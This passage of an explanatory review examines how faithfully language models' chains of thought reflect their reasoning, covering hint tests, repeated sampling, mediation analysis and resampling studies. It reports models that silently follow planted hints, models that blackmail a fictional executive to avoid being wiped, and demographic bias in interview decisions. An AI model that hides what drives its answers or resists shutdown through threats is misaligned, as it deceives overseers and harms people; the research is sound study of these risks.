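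This test can't show which proof a model used, because a critical sentence appears in every proof. Deleting P1, which appears only in the PIN proof, doesn't show this either, because the conclusion still follows from the fingerprint and from the escort.

This is an example of causal overdetermination, in which an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Two people might press separate switches at the same moment, when either switch alone would turn on a lamp. For each person, the answer to "would the lamp have come on without them?" is yes, although at least one of them turned it on.

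Deleting P1 therefore leaves the answer at "true" whether the fingerprint was only a backup or the model used it together with the PIN.

Deleting more premises doesn't solve the problem for a perfect reasoner. The seven vault premises have $2^7 = 128$ subsets, and 53 of them imply that Emma may enter. One program might try the PIN, then the fingerprint, then the escort, and stop at the first success. Another might try them in the opposite order, and a third might work out every consequence before it answers. All three would answer "true" for those 53 subsets and "false" for the other 75, so no series of deletions could show which program was running, even though the faithful explanation of the original answer is different for each.

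Real models make mistakes, so we can learn more about them from deletion. The table shows what we could learn from three deletions about a model that originally answered "true".

| Deleted | Routes left | If the answer is still "true" | If the answer becomes "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | fingerprint, escort | The model may or may not have used the PIN | The answer depended on P1, and the model has overlooked two valid routes |
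| P2 and P3 | PIN | The model can probably use the PIN route, but may not have done so originally | The model can't reliably use the PIN route alone, so a PIN proof of the original answer is doubtful |
| P3 and P6 | none | The model doesn't need a valid proof to answer "true" | The model may have relied on any of the routes |

The last row is a necessary control for the one above it. A model that answers "true" whenever a person has at least one listed fact would pass the test of the PIN route, but it would also answer "true" when P3 and P6 are deleted and nothing supports that answer.

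Sanyal and colleagues used deletion differently, to test whether ProofWriter's steps depend only on the premises it cites. They took rule bases on which it had made errors, removed everything irrelevant and then put sentences back. In one case, the premises were that blue people are quiet and that Chris is blue. ProofWriter correctly concluded that Chris is quiet and cited both premises. After the researchers added that Steve is blue, it concluded that Dave is quiet, although no premise mentioned a Dave. It still cited the same two premises, so the sentence about Steve had changed the conclusion without appearing in the proof.

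This is direct evidence that a proof can omit something that influenced a step. But the researchers chose the cases by hand from rule bases that had already caused errors, so we can't tell how often this happens. The step in this example was also invalid. When ProofWriter's conclusion is correct, an extra influence would be harder to notice, because the conclusion might be the same without it.

### Looking inside the model

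Intervening inside the network could in principle distinguish routes that deletion can't. Researchers would first record the network's internal values while it answers the original question about Emma. They would then run it again, replacing the values that represent the PIN step with values from a run in which her PIN was wrong, while keeping the recorded values for the fingerprint and the escort so that neither could take over as a backup.

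If the answer changed to "false", it depended on the PIN route. If it stayed "true", either the model hadn't used the PIN or another route also supported the answer. Blocking the routes in different combinations could distinguish these cases. For example, if the answer survived blocking either the PIN or the fingerprint but not both, either route was enough to support it. However, the values that represent each route are difficult to find, and the network may not keep the routes separate.

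Studies of multi-step reasoning in models have made some progress on this. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such studies, describes how Hou and colleagues used attention patterns in GPT-2 and LLaMA to reconstruct the tree of steps behind an answer. They found that lower layers often select the relevant statements and higher layers carry out the reasoning. If a similar method showed that the model in the vault example had selected P1, P4 and P6, that would be better evidence for the PIN route than a printed proof. But as Pan and colleagues warn, finding information inside a model does not establish that the model used it.

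The survey also covers a small transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through a tree. The network worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level of the tree per layer, and stored partial paths at particular positions in its input. This describes in detail the procedure the network actually used, but a tree has only one path between any two points, so the network never had the choice of several correct routes that a model answering the question about Emma would have.

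Yang and colleagues looked for intermediate conclusions by studying questions that require an unstated link, such as a person who connects two facts. According to the survey, models that reasoned in two steps formed an internal representation of the link, while models that took a shortcut did not. When the researchers removed the questions that allowed shortcuts, performance fell by nearly a factor of three. In Emma's case, the link is her clearance. Finding it inside the model would be evidence that the model did not rely on the escort alone, but it would not show whether the model used the PIN or the fingerprint, because both lead to clearance.

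Pan and colleagues conclude from studies like these that models often use several pathways at once, and that one written explanation can capture at most one of them. "At most one" seems too strong, since a single text could mention both the PIN and the fingerprint. But if the general point is right, it might appear to support generating several explanations, because three could describe three pathways.

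Unlike Emma's three proofs, the pathways in the survey include memorised associations, rules of thumb and direct shortcuts from the question to the answer, alongside step-by-step reasoning. A model might combine the PIN proof with a tendency to answer "true" about people with several listed facts. The fingerprint and escort proofs would not help us understand that combination, and a system trained to output only valid proofs could never report the tendency.

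## Whether repeated sampling brings out influences that one explanation omits

A chain of thought, unlike a valid proof, can mention an influence that isn't a premise. Suppose someone adds to the question about Emma that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "false", and the model switches from "true" to "false". The first chain of thought might not mention the professor's opinion, but one from another run might. Zaman and Srivastava measured how often this happens by sampling many chains for the same question.

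### The hint test

Their experiment builds on the hint test, which checks whether a chain of thought mentions a planted hint that changed the answer. The score is how often the chain of thought mentions the hint when the answer has changed to match it.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023). As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team ordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers but never mentioned the ordering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when hints changed a model's answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

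More recent results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

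The scores also depend heavily on what counts as a mention. Young's main classifier, Claude Sonnet 4, checked for signs that the chain relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second classifier searched for telltale phrases and passed only the chains without them to a panel of three language models. The overall rate under this second classifier was 82.6%. The table shows the rates for the five text hints, in percent.

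| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

For the professor's opinion, the two classifiers differ by 43 percentage points on the same chains. The phrase search matched any chain containing a phrase such as "the professor believes", even if the chain went on to give other reasons for its answer.

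A professor's opinion in the user's message is also fairly easy for a model to mention. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 models cues about a user's preferences, such as their political views. The cues appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a set of emails, and either stated the preference or left the model to infer it. The researchers counted a chain of thought only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool (by 8 to 77 percentage points) and when they had to infer the preference. Bringing out influences like these would probably take more samples.

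Models mention hints far more often when asked directly. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) found that 11 models mentioned a hint in their chains of thought in 20.7% of trials, but said they had noticed it in 99.4% when asked afterwards. These figures include trials in which the hint did not change the answer, so they aren't comparable with Young's. The later admissions are weak evidence about the original answer, because the question was still in the conversation and the model could have first noticed the hint when asked. When Mehta instructed models in advance to report any hints, they reported some in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

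### Sampling many chains

Young ran each prompt only once, so those results don't show whether another chain would have mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava tested this mainly with three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and gemma-3-4b-it. They used three sets of questions about science and general knowledge, and three kinds of hint:

- The professor hint is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is right.
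- The metadata hint gives an answer in XML, a format for labelling data.
- The black-square hint marks an option with black squares, after four solved examples in which the squares mark the correct option.

The hint always pointed to a randomly chosen option other than the model's original answer. With one chain per question, about 80% or more of the chains in which the model switched its answer did not acknowledge the hint, for every model, dataset and hint. For the metadata and black-square hints, nearly all of these chains did not acknowledge the hint.

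Zaman and Srivastava thought that many of these chains might be incomplete rather than unfaithful, in which case another chain might include what the first omitted. They therefore sampled 128 chains for each hinted question. Let $n$ be the number of chains that end in the hinted answer and $c$ the number of those that mention the hint. Their measure is

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right],$$

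where the average is over questions. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ chains that contain no mention, so faithful@$k$ is the chance that a random selection contains at least one. When $n$ is large, this is close to the $1-(1-q)^k$ formula for finding a rare proof.

With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b-it's faithful@$k$ reached nearly 0.9 at $k = 16$, averaged over the datasets. The two Llama models improved more slowly and stayed below 0.5. More samples hardly helped with the metadata and black-square hints. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that models treat a person's recommendation as worth acknowledging, but not a piece of formatting.

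A repeat of the experiment on two of the datasets used larger models. Llama-3.3-70B followed a similar pattern. It exceeded 0.8 with 32 samples under the professor hint but changed little under the other hints. Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, improved with more samples under all three hints, and it improved most under the professor hint.

From these results, Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of what the hint test labels unfaithfulness is better described as incompleteness.

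### How many chains still omit the hint

The faithful@$k$ score can be high even when most chains omit the hint. For example, all 128 chains for a question might end in the hinted answer while 8 of them mention the hint.

| Chains selected ($k$) | Chance of at least one mention | Average number of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 23% | 0.25 |
| 16 | 67% | 1 |
| 32 | 91% | 2 |

The score rises from 6% to 91%, but 94% of the chains remain silent about the hint throughout.

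The result for gemma-3-4b-it is probably similar. When Zaman and Srivastava sampled one chain per question, 17% to 20% of the chains for its switched answers acknowledged the professor, depending on the dataset. If the rate were 18% on every question, faithful@16 would be 0.96. A score near 0.9 is therefore about what we would expect from a model that omits the hint roughly four times out of five.

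A serious objection to treating faithful@$k$ as a measure of faithfulness is that mentioning an influence in one run doesn't make the explanation from another run faithful. Someone who asks the question once will most likely get an explanation that omits the influence, and it doesn't help them that the model could have written one that mentions it.

Someone who collects 16 chains is in a better position but may not know which to believe. In the example, on average, one chain would credit the professor and 15 would give other reasons. A reader who trusted the most common explanation would discard the only one that named the hint. Zaman and Srivastava had planted the hint, so they knew what to look for. Someone looking for an unknown influence would have to pick it out from everything the chains mention, including details that made no difference to the answer.

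Errors in detecting mentions make the measure still harder to interpret, because one false detection is enough for a group of $k$ chains to count as a success. Zaman and Srivastava used the language model gpt-oss-20b to judge whether a chain acknowledged the hint's influence, and compared its decisions with their own on 100 chains. It agreed with them on 80%, but only 36% of the chains it flagged acknowledged the influence, and it found only 31% of all the chains that did. These percentages imply that it flagged 14 chains, nine of them wrongly, and missed 11 others.

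The judge therefore wrongly flagged about 11% of the silent chains. If it did so independently for each chain, a group of 16 silent chains would contain at least one false detection about 84% of the time. The flat results for the metadata and black-square hints show that it can't have made mistakes this often with every hint, but the scores for the professor hint could still be considerably too high. Missed mentions would lower those scores, so the net error is unknown. GPT-4o wrongly flagged only one of the same 100 chains, so repeating the faithful@$k$ experiment with it as the judge would help to show how far off the scores are.

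### Do the silent chains share the same cause?

Zaman and Srivastava discuss the worry that faithful@$k$ just selects the occasional runs in which the model is faithful. Alternatively, the hint might shape the reasoning in every run, even though only some chains mention it. They accept that faithful@$k$ can't distinguish these possibilities for an individual question, but they argue that the overall pattern favours the hint shaping every run.

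Two of their arguments are weak. They say that the steady rise with $k$ doesn't fit faithfulness that occurs at random, but purely random mentions would also produce a rise, and for a fixed set of questions the chance of at least one mention can't fall as $k$ grows. They also say that random faithfulness should produce similar growth for every hint, differing only in the base rate, but a difference in the base rate is enough to explain the results. If a model mentions one hint in 0.1% of chains and another in 13%, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains is 1.6% for the first and 89% for the second, so the same random process would produce one curve that looks flat and another that looks steep.

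A better reply compares the answers with and without the hint. Suppose the model chooses option A in 4 of 128 runs without the hint and in 100 of 128 runs with it. Roughly 96 of those 100 answers are then due to the hint. If only 8 of the 100 chains mention the professor, the hint must also have influenced most of the 92 runs whose chains don't. The 8 chains therefore reveal an influence that was present in nearly all the other runs but missing from their explanations. A reader who notices the mention can also test it by deleting the professor's sentence and rerunning the model.

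This reply supports a claim about what influences the model over many runs, but the other 92 chains are still incomplete. A reader who had only one of them would miss the main reason for the answer.

### Whether a silent chain affects the answer

A chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint could still be a true but partial account of the model's reasoning if its text helped to produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava tested this with causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step from the part that doesn't. They measured how much of the hint's effect on the probability of the hinted answer passed through the chain of thought.

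Let $x$ be the original question and $c$ the chain written for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the chain written for that version. If $p_h(x, c)$ is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after reading $x$ and $c$, then

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c)-p_h(x,c)\big], \qquad \text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big].$$

The natural direct effect (NDE) is the effect of adding the hint to the question while keeping the original chain. The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the effect of replacing the chain with the one the model writes when given the hint, without adding the hint to the question. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with the original question and chain. If adding the hint alone raises this to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If replacing the chain alone raises it to 45%, the indirect effect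 is 35 points.

Zaman and Srivastava applied the method to chains that did not mention the hint. Under the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect on two datasets for Llama-3-8B, but smaller on two datasets for gemma-3-4b-it. The direct effect was generally larger under the metadata hint, while the indirect effect was generally larger under the black squares hint. For Qwen-3-32B, the indirect effect of the metadata hint was negative, so the chains written under that hint made the hinted answer less likely.

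This is Zaman and Srivastava's strongest evidence that a silent chain needn't be purely post-hoc, because it shows that the hint can change the text and that the text can then change the answer. But the size of the indirect effect is hard to interpret. The sample chains in the paper end by stating an answer, such as "So, the answer is: A) Yes." If the chains in the mediation test did the same, part of the effect may come from the model repeating the stated answer.

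A text can also affect the answer without revealing what shaped the text. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to say whether a coin can be transported along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model argues in its chain that the coin would sink or be unable to move freely, and it answers "no". With a professor's hint in favour of "yes", it argues that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along. That argument may well have led the model to its answer, but a reader who saw only this chain would think the model had simply made a judgement about mercury.

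In a case like this, it is reasonable to call the chain incomplete. It would be a much better account if it added that the professor's opinion had made the model favour "yes", and the argument about mercury could stay. "Incomplete" fits less well when most of the effect is direct, as with the metadata hint. The chain's stated reasons may then have contributed little to the answer, so adding the hint would not make them an accurate account of why the model gave it.

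An incomplete explanation can also leave out something important. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, on arithmetic problems with hints that were correct 75% of the time, so a model could get about 75% of the answers right just by following the hints. During training, the models followed wrong hints much more often but still rarely mentioned them. The paper calls this "a completeness failure". If a model copies the hint and does no arithmetic, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint omits the only thing that determined the answer.

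In a brief reply to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues acknowledge the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable degree of unfaithfulness remains a dangerous risk. Their reply concerns how much unfaithfulness is acceptable and does not address the argument about repeated sampling.

The two papers' positions are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues also recognise omissions that make a chain "lossy, not false", such as the lookup table missing from Claude's account of 36 + 59. They call rationalisations of hints "actively misleading" because the chain describes a decision process the model didn't use. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a hinted chain is lossy or misleading. The mediation results suggest that the answer varies with the model and the hint, so it would be a mistake to judge all silent chains the same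 way.

Barez and colleagues also point out that a high rate of mentions wouldn't establish faithfulness. A chain can mention the hint and still include steps that had no effect, or leave out other influences. Even from a faithful@$k$ of 1, we would therefore learn nothing about influences that the experimenters hadn't planted.

Researchers can also look for the hint's influence inside the model. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal values, to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model wrote any of its chain of thought predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole chain, and probes applied after the chain did better. The early probes' accuracy suggests that the model's tendency to use a hint is partly detectable before it writes anything.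 But every run from the same prompt starts with the same internal values, so an early probe can't show which of 16 runs will follow the hint.

### Disagreement among faithfulness measures

Other tests often give different results on the same chains. Zaman and Srivastava applied the filler-token test and the unlearning test to the chains that had failed the hint test. The filler-token test replaces the chain with three dots. In the unlearning test, they trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time, then asked the question again without a chain. They counted the chain as faithful if forgetting any one step changed the answer.

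When Llama-3.2-3B answered one set of science questions with the professor hint, 54 of its chains failed the hint test. Of those 54, 16 counted as faithful under the filler-token test. The unlearning test could assess only 34 of them, and 32 of those counted as faithful. For gemma-3-4b-it on the same questions, only 15% of the chains counted as faithful under the filler-token test and 13% under the unlearning test.

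Much of the disagreement follows from how the tests work. The unlearning test applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without its chain. In most such cases, replacing the chain with dots would also leave the answer unchanged, so the filler-token test would count the chain as unfaithful. That test measures whether the model needs the written text, while the unlearning test measures whether the answer depends on knowledge stored in the model that also appears in the text. A model could answer from that knowledge without writing anything down, and the tests would then disagree even though both results were correct.

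*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared faithfulness measures by training models to score well on one and then testing them on the others. Contextual measures, such as the filler-token test, change the chain or the prompt, while parametric measures, such as unlearning, change the model's stored knowledge. For each question, the researchers sampled several chains and trained the model on the highest-scoring one. In some versions, they also trained it to avoid the lowest-scoring one. They left out the hint test because its results depend so much on how one decides whether a chain mentions the hint.

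Training on the unlearning measure raised the contextual scores in 24 of 30 comparisons on one dataset and 23 of 25 on another. Training on one contextual measure raised the score on another less often, in 45 of 72 comparisons on the first dataset and 51 of 72 on the second.

Improving one score sometimes worsened another. One score improves when inserting a mistake into the chain makes the original answer less likely. Another improves when paraphrasing part of the chain leaves the answer unchanged. Training on the first worsened the second in 8 of 12 comparisons. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to inserted mistakes may also react to harmless changes in wording. They do not claim that any of the measures is correct, because there is no independent record of the model's reasoning to check them against.

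## Measuring what reasoning steps do by resampling the chain of thought

The hint test gives one result for a whole chain of thought, but a chain can run to hundreds of sentences, and a few may matter far more than the rest. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single chain can't show which ones. A prompt defines a distribution over possible chains, and any chain we read is one sample from it. To find out what a sentence does, we have to compare many samples with and without it.

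Nobody can list the whole distribution of possible chains of thought, so Macar and colleagues keep the start of a chain and run the model again from that point, which they call resampling. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), by much the same team, had introduced the method a few months earlier and used it to find the sentences that steer a model's solutions to mathematics problems.

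The final answer can depend on where the model restarts. In *Beyond the Last Answer*, Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025) restarted chains for competition mathematics problems after each shift in the reasoning, marked by words such as "Wait". Taking the most common of the resulting answers raised accuracy by up to 13% over the original chain's answer.

### Comparing answers with and without a sentence

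To measure the effect of a sentence $S$, Bogdan and colleagues cut the chain of thought just before $S$ and have the model continue 100 times. They discard the continuations that open with a sentence close in meaning to $S$, because those are little evidence of what happens without $S$. Then they cut the chain just after $S$, continue it another 100 times, and compare the final answers.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If $P(a)$ is the share of continuations without $S$ that end in answer $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the share with $S$, then

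$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

This measure is zero when the two distributions are the same. The researchers count two sentences as different in meaning if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is below the median for all pairs.

Suppose a model that sometimes makes mistakes is answering the question about Emma, and $S$ is "Emma entered the correct PIN, so she has clearance." When the model continues after $S$, 90 of 100 runs end in "true". When it continues from just before $S$, 75 of 100 do. But in 50 of those 100 runs the next sentence restates the PIN step, and 45 of these end in "true". Only 30 of the other 50 do. The importance of $S$ is therefore

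$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.9} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.1} \approx 0.31.$$

Without the filter, it would be only 0.09.

A simpler method is to stop the model after each sentence and force it to answer. Bogdan and colleagues tried this and found that it misses the effect of sentences that make a plan. In one of their examples, the model has to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts towards 20, because each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, but the correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. In its thirteenth sentence, the model decides to convert the number to decimal first. When it continues from there, it reaches 19 much more often. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't show the improvement, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

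The same difference appeared across 20 chains from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Calculations had the largest effects on forced answers. When the model could finish its reasoning, plans and changes of direction mattered more.

### When a deleted idea comes back

A model may skip the PIN step at the cut and write it five sentences later. The measure above would count that run as lacking the PIN step, even though the model wrote it before answering.

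Macar and colleagues define a sentence's resilience as the number of times they have to intervene before its content stops reappearing. After each resampling, they search the new text for the closest match to the deleted sentence. If the match is close enough, they cut the chain there and resample again.

They also introduce a stricter measure of importance, using only continuations where nothing similar to the sentence appears after the cut. In the vault example, suppose that 25 of the 50 runs that opened differently mentioned the PIN later, and 22 of those ended in "true". The other 25 never mentioned it, and 8 of them ended in "true".

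| Continuations compared with those that keep the PIN step | Runs | Ending in "true" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs from before the PIN step | 100 | 75% | 0.09 |
| Runs whose next sentence differs in meaning | 50 | 60% | 0.31 |
| Runs in which the PIN step never returns | 25 | 32% | 0.97 |

The stricter measure selects runs by what happens after the cut, which can bias it. In some runs, the model might misread the question and, as a result, ignore the PIN and answer "false". The measure would count those wrong answers as effects of the missing PIN step, even though the misreading caused them.

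### Stated self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a scenario that Lynch and colleagues designed to test whether models would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to expose him, and their chains of thought include sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Most readers would take such a sentence as the reason for the threat.

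The researchers collected 20 chains that led to blackmail from each of four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence by its function.

Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, usually disappearing after one to four rounds. Their effect under the stricter measure was about 0.001 to 0.003, which would correspond to a change of two to four percentage points if there were two equally likely outcomes. Plans, such as a decision to email Kyle a threat, had larger effects.

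The low score for self-preservation is more informative than the high score for plans. All types of sentence had similar effects under the ordinary measure, and plans stood out only under the stricter one. Plans would score highly on the stricter measure almost by definition, because a run in which no plan for blackmail ever appears will rarely end in blackmail. Self-preservation scored low even though the category included plans that emphasised survival, which should, if anything, have raised its score.

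Two sets of 100 runs from the same evenly split distribution would differ by about 0.01 on average through chance alone. The published scores are smaller, possibly because most of the runs compared had the same outcome, which would leave little room for any sentence to show an effect.

Deleting a sentence about survival also leaves the reasons for it in place, because the prompt still contains the information about the wipe and the instruction to consider what the situation means for Alex's ability to pursue its goals. A tendency towards self-preservation could therefore affect every run, whether or not the model writes it down. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. They do have good evidence that the stated reason had little effect once the model had begun to reason.

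How often a reason appears in a model's chains of thought is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's decision. Someone who reads 20 chains that all mention survival therefore has only weak evidence that survival strongly affects the decision.

Handwritten edits are a misleading test of such effects because a model often ignores or overrides text that it would not have generated itself. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten doubts and ethical objections barely changed the blackmail rate, while similar sentences that the model generated at the same point reduced it by up to 100%.

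### Moving hinted reasoning into an unhinted prompt

Resampling can also show where in a chain of thought an unmentioned hint has its effect. Macar and colleagues moved the chain one sentence at a time, whereas Zaman and Srivastava swapped the whole chain at once in their mediation test.

The researchers gave each multiple-choice question to the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model 100 times with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of responses giving the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then placed the chain's first sentence after the question without the hint and had the model continue from there 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, then the first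 three, and so on to the end of the chain.

The model gave the hinted answer more often when it received more of the chain, even though it had never seen the hint. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint biases many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. They call this "nudged reasoning" and contrast it with the view that the model settles on an answer and then invents a justification. Their earlier post, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, adds that such chains are hard to detect by looking for logical gaps.

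The rising curves are weaker evidence for this than they look. The researchers chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, so the share of hinted answers had to be high by the end. A chain that reached the same wrong answer by chance, without a hint, would also produce a rising curve. Comparing the two kinds of chain would show how much of the shape is due to the hint. Across all the chains, the word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often when the model had the hint, and this result doesn't have the same problem.

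Another experiment suggests that a hint can settle the answer almost immediately. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 anecdotes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Adding a hint in favour of the writer raised the share of answers that sided with the writer from 37% to 95%. Without the hint, 58% of the chains had at least one step that lastingly changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, compared with 15% with the hint. In their example chain, the probability of the hinted answer was close to 100% throughout.

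The results are compatible, because Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt when they resampled, while Macar and colleagues removed the hint. A hint can determine a model's answer from the start and still bias the chain of thought enough to sway a model that hasn't seen the hint. The cue was also much stronger than many of the hints, which only had to change 10% of the answers.

Other researchers have begun to reuse the procedure. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applies it to 40 chains that answer medical questions without mentioning a misleading cue. It cuts each chain every four sentences and resamples 30 times per cut, which takes about a thirteenth as many runs as the original. An informal follow-up on a personal website, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, gives the original chains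 to two smaller models.

### Which considerations decide an interview

The post *Global CoT analysis* describes both papers as studies of a single chain and its resamples, and proposes comparing many chains instead. The last study in *Thought Branches* already does this for job applications, where models sometimes treat candidates differently by ethnicity or gender but almost never mention either in a chain of thought.

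Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. Each résumé was tested under four names, stereotypically Black or White and female or male. The researchers chose eight résumés on which the model was undecided, favouring an interview 46% of the time on average. They generated 500 chains for each combination of résumé and name, or 16,000 in total.

Running 100 continuations from every sentence would have been far too expensive. They ran one instead, and pooled the results of similar sentences. For each résumé, they replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and sorted the sentences into 32 clusters by meaning. The effect of a cluster $C$ is

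$$\text{Effect}(C) = \mathbb{E}_{s_i \in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_i) - p(\text{yes} \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})\,\big],$$

the average change in the probability of an interview when the model writes a sentence from that cluster.

The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview the most, by 7.5 percentage points for one résumé. Macar and colleagues suggest that it lowers the standard, since an interview is less of a commitment than a job. For another résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual in English and Spanish reduced the chance by 5.9 points, an effect one would not guess from reading a chain.

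They also report that describing a candidate as overqualified tends to lead to rejection. "So maybe he's too senior" reduced the chance of an interview for one résumé by 2.7 points, but "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it for four others by 1.0 to 1.3 points. The measure may explain this, because it compares each sentence with what the model would otherwise have written next. After several remarks about a candidate's seniority, "maybe he's overqualified" could be milder than the likely alternatives. Effects of about one point could also be noise.

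To study bias, the researchers compared the chains of thought for the Black female and White male names. Considerations that came up more often for the Black female candidate tended to have more positive effects (correlation 0.25). In a separate regression, the presence or absence of 16 kinds of sentence accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between the two names.

The 77.5% is probably too high as an estimate of how much the considerations caused, because the regression uses only which sentences appeared, not what happened after resampling. Macar and colleagues point out that "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no causal effect, because the decision has already been made. If any of the 16 kinds included sentences like this, they would have accounted for part of the difference in the regression without helping to cause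 it.

Even so, many chains here reveal an influence that no single chain mentions. The evidence is how often each consideration appears under each name, which a list of explanations wouldn't provide. Suppose the model mentions seniority in 25% of chains for one name and 20% for the other. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 1,100 chains per name. A recruiter who read three explanations, or asked for ten different ones in a single response, couldn't detect it. The recruiter would learn more from one chain marked with each sentence's effect on the decision.

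### What the measure can miss

Suppose we delete the PIN step from a chain about Emma, and in nearly every continuation the model uses the escort instead. The answer is still "true", so the PIN step has an importance close to zero, even though the original chain used it to reach its conclusion. The same overdetermination makes deleting premises hard to interpret, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully deal with it. Du and colleagues note that even a logically necessary step can have no measured effect if the model reliably works it out again whenever it restarts.

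A high score shows that the text changed the answer, but not how the network used the text. Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with an internal test that blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The two sets of results correlated only weakly, at 0.20 on average. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention is meant to isolate direct effects, while resampling measures the total effect, with some noise.

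The scores also depend on the researchers' settings. At a temperature of zero, the model would write the same continuation every time, leaving no alternatives to compare. The similarity threshold matters too. "Emma's PIN is correct, so she has clearance" and "Emma's fingerprint matches, so she has clearance" share most of their words. If their embeddings are similar enough to meet the threshold, the filter will discard the runs in which the model switched from one proof to the other.

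Resampling works best when a model is undecided. Bogdan and colleagues tested 1,000 problems and chose ten that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. When a model nearly always continues in the same way, few runs are left after filtering, and Du and colleagues criticise the resulting estimates as very noisy.

They have two further objections to KL divergence. It has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it. It can also be large for irrelevant reasons. If we only want to know why the model chose option A, a sentence that leaves A at 50% but moves most of the remaining probability from B to C still gets a high score.

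Du and colleagues instead use the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. It is the probability of the chain's final answer after the step minus the probability before it. They estimate each probability from 50 continuations. In the vault example, the PIN step has an advantage of 90% − 75% = 15 percentage points. This avoids the similarity filter, but the runs from before the step include those in which the model writes the step anyway. A step that the model always writes next therefore has an advantage of zero, however much the answer depends on it.

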